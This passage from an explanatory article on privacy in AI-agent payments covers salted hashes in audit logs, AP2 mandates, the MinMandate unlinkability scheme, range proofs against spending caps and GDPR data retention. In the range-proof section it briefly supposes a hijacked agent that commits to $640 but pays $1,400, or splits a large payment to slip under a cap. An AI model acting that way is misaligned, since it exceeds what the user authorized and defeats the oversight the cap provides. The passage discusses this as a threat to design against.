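To prevent this, the software adds a long random value, called a salt, before hashing, so the reader has to guess the salt as well as the name. The RFC Editor's standard recommends at least 128 random bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, and requires a new salt for each value. If the software used the same salt every time, the clinic's hash would be identical in every record, and a reader could count Maya's visits without knowing where she went. Revealing that salt once would also expose all the other records to guessing.

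The company has to keep the salts out of the log, because anyone with a record's salt can again try a million amounts to find the right one. Racioppi's description of the log mentions neither the salts nor where to keep them.

Other parts of a record can reveal what the hash hides. A mandate in Racioppi's design can declare a purpose, which the system copies into every record to help show that the company used the data for nothing else. If Maya's mandate gives "fertility treatment" as its purpose, hiding the clinic's name achieves little. A broader purpose, such as "medical expenses", would probably serve the auditor just as well.

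### How payments can reveal a task

A mandate can be recognized when it appears again, even if its fields are hidden. The RFC Editor's standard warns that recipients who compare what they received can tell that they have seen the same signed record, even if it disclosed nothing to either of them. Its remedy is to issue a batch of copies with different keys and salts and rounded or randomized times, and to use a new copy for each recipient. This stops recipients from linking the copies unless the issuer cooperates with them.

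Several ordinary payments can reveal a private fact when someone links them. Suppose Maya's agent arranges treatment abroad and pays for a flight, a hotel, a laboratory test and the clinic. The airline and the hotel each learn little, but if they pooled their records with the laboratory's, they could work out why she is travelling.

In *MinMandate*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) design a payment system to protect against two such threats. One is the user's wallet, which checks every payment in a task and can trace each one back to that task. The other is merchants who pool their records. In AP2, the agent's signing key stays the same throughout a task, so these merchants can use it to link the payments they receive.

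In MinMandate, the user still approves one mandate for the whole task, but the two checks work differently:

- The wallet checks each payment against a "policy credential", a cryptographic proof that the payment is within an approved mandate. The proof reveals neither what else the mandate allows nor which mandate it is, and its size is constant.
- The wallet then issues a ticket that works once. The merchant accepts this as proof of payment and never sees the mandate or its signing key.

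Gao and colleagues prove that, within their threat model, MinMandate prevents an agent from getting an unauthorized payment accepted (authorization soundness) and prevents the wallet and merchants from connecting the payments (unlinkability). In their experiments, the wallet could trace every payment to its task under AP2, but did no better than random guessing under MinMandate. Merchants who pooled their payment requests could reconstruct the user's task in 47% of cases under AP2 and 8% under MinMandate. A MinMandate payment took 197 milliseconds and needed less than half as much data as an AP2 payment.

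The 8% figure applies only if the merchants have nothing but their payment requests to compare. The airline, the hotel and the clinic would all know Maya's name, so they could link her payments without the mandate. The protection is therefore strongest for purchases that don't require a name or address, such as paid articles or data. Gao and colleagues also assume that an AP2 wallet can see the full mandate, which seems too pessimistic because AP2 requires agents to hide list entries that don't apply. But hiding them wouldn't stop the tracing, since the wallet would still receive the same signed mandate each time.

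MinMandate protects payments that the user has approved in advance, but it doesn't hide a proposal from a human approver. If the $1,400 payment goes to Ana for review, she still has to see enough of it to decide, regardless of what MinMandate hides from the wallet and the merchants.

### Proving that an amount is below the cap

A range proof shows that a hidden number lies within certain limits without revealing the number. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes using these proofs for agents. If a user's mandate allows a purchase of up to $100, the agent can prove that the user signed the mandate and that the price is within the limit, without revealing either number. An agent that tried to spend more couldn't produce a valid proof, and the payment would fail.

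One common method, with Maya's $1,000 cap and a payment of $640, works as follows:

1. The agent commits to the amount. This is similar to publishing a salted hash, except that others can do arithmetic on the hidden number.
2. The verifier subtracts the hidden amount from 1,000. The result is a commitment to the difference, 360, which the verifier still can't read.
3. The agent commits separately to each of the difference's ten binary digits (360 is 256 + 64 + 32 + 8) and proves that every digit is 0 or 1.
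4. The verifier checks that the hidden digits, multiplied by 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, add up to the hidden difference.

Ten binary digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 1,023 but no negative number. Subtracting a $1,400 payment from the $1,000 cap gives −400, so no set of digits would pass the check. A payment of exactly $1,000 gives 0 and passes, which matches a rule that reviews only amounts above the cap. The agent needs a second proof that the amount isn't negative.

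The execution point could use this proof to run small payments automatically without learning their amounts. But the proof is about the number the agent committed to, so something has to ensure that the payment matches that number. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could commit to $640 and pay $1,400. If a bank makes the transfer, it can compare the two, but then the bank knows the amount. A separate proof for each payment also doesn't stop an agent from splitting a large payment into smaller ones, unless the proof also covers the running total.

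Hiding payment amounts may not hide what Maya most wants to keep private. According to TACEO's *Protocol reference*, the documentation for a system that keeps amounts off a public blockchain, observers can still count payments, see when each one happened and map who pays whom. Four payments to a fertility clinic in six weeks would tell them a lot, even with the amounts hidden. The service receiving the payment and the intermediary processing it still know the price.

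A range proof also can't replace review. An agent that can't prove the amount is below the cap has to send the payment to a person, who then learns that it is above the cap and probably needs to see the exact amount.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose requires (data minimisation) and to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Racioppi discusses these two duties alongside Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. An agent that only pays medical bills is probably not high-risk. Maya's employer can't prove that anyone approved the $1,400 payment if it deletes everything, but keeping everything would build up a file on its employees' health.

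The RFC Editor's standard advises everyone involved not to store signed records longer than strictly necessary, including in log files. It notes that a recipient may need to keep only the result of its check and the data it uses. Leaking signed records is worse than leaking ordinary ones because outsiders can verify that the signed ones are genuine. The standard allows exceptions for needs such as a legal audit, if the storage is secure and someone has assessed the effect on privacy.

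AP2 allows the evidence to be kept separately, with the clinic holding the Checkout Mandate and its receipt, and the wallet provider holding the Payment Mandate and its receipt. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, notes that both mandates contain the same hash of the checkout. An investigator can use this hash to match them in a dispute, so Maya's employer may not need a copy of either. The clinic and the wallet provider could also use it to match their records without a dispute, so the separation depends partly on their choosing not to.

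The employer could keep different parts of its own log for different periods. The notification is no longer useful once someone has decided on the payment. The clinic's name, the invoice and the salts matter for as long as anyone can challenge the payment. The time, the decision, the approver's signature and the salted hashes reveal much less, so the employer can keep them longer.

Salted hashes let the employer delete the clinic's name even when nobody can edit the log. Each record in Racioppi's log contains a hash that depends on the record before it, so removing one would break the chain. If the log holds only a salted hash of the clinic's name, and the name and salt are stored elsewhere, the employer can delete both and leave the chain intact. The remaining hash proves that a record existed, but nobody can use it to recover the name or test a guess. The system in *Secure Autonomous Agent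 Payments* instead writes a permanent blockchain record for every authorized payment, so whatever that record reveals stays public.

Deletion also removes evidence that might be needed later. If the employer deletes the clinic's name and salt after one year, and an auditor suspects after two that the clinic never existed, the auditor can't use the log to find out. The employer should therefore base the retention period on how long it remains subject to claims and audits, and tell Maya the period before she signs the mandate.
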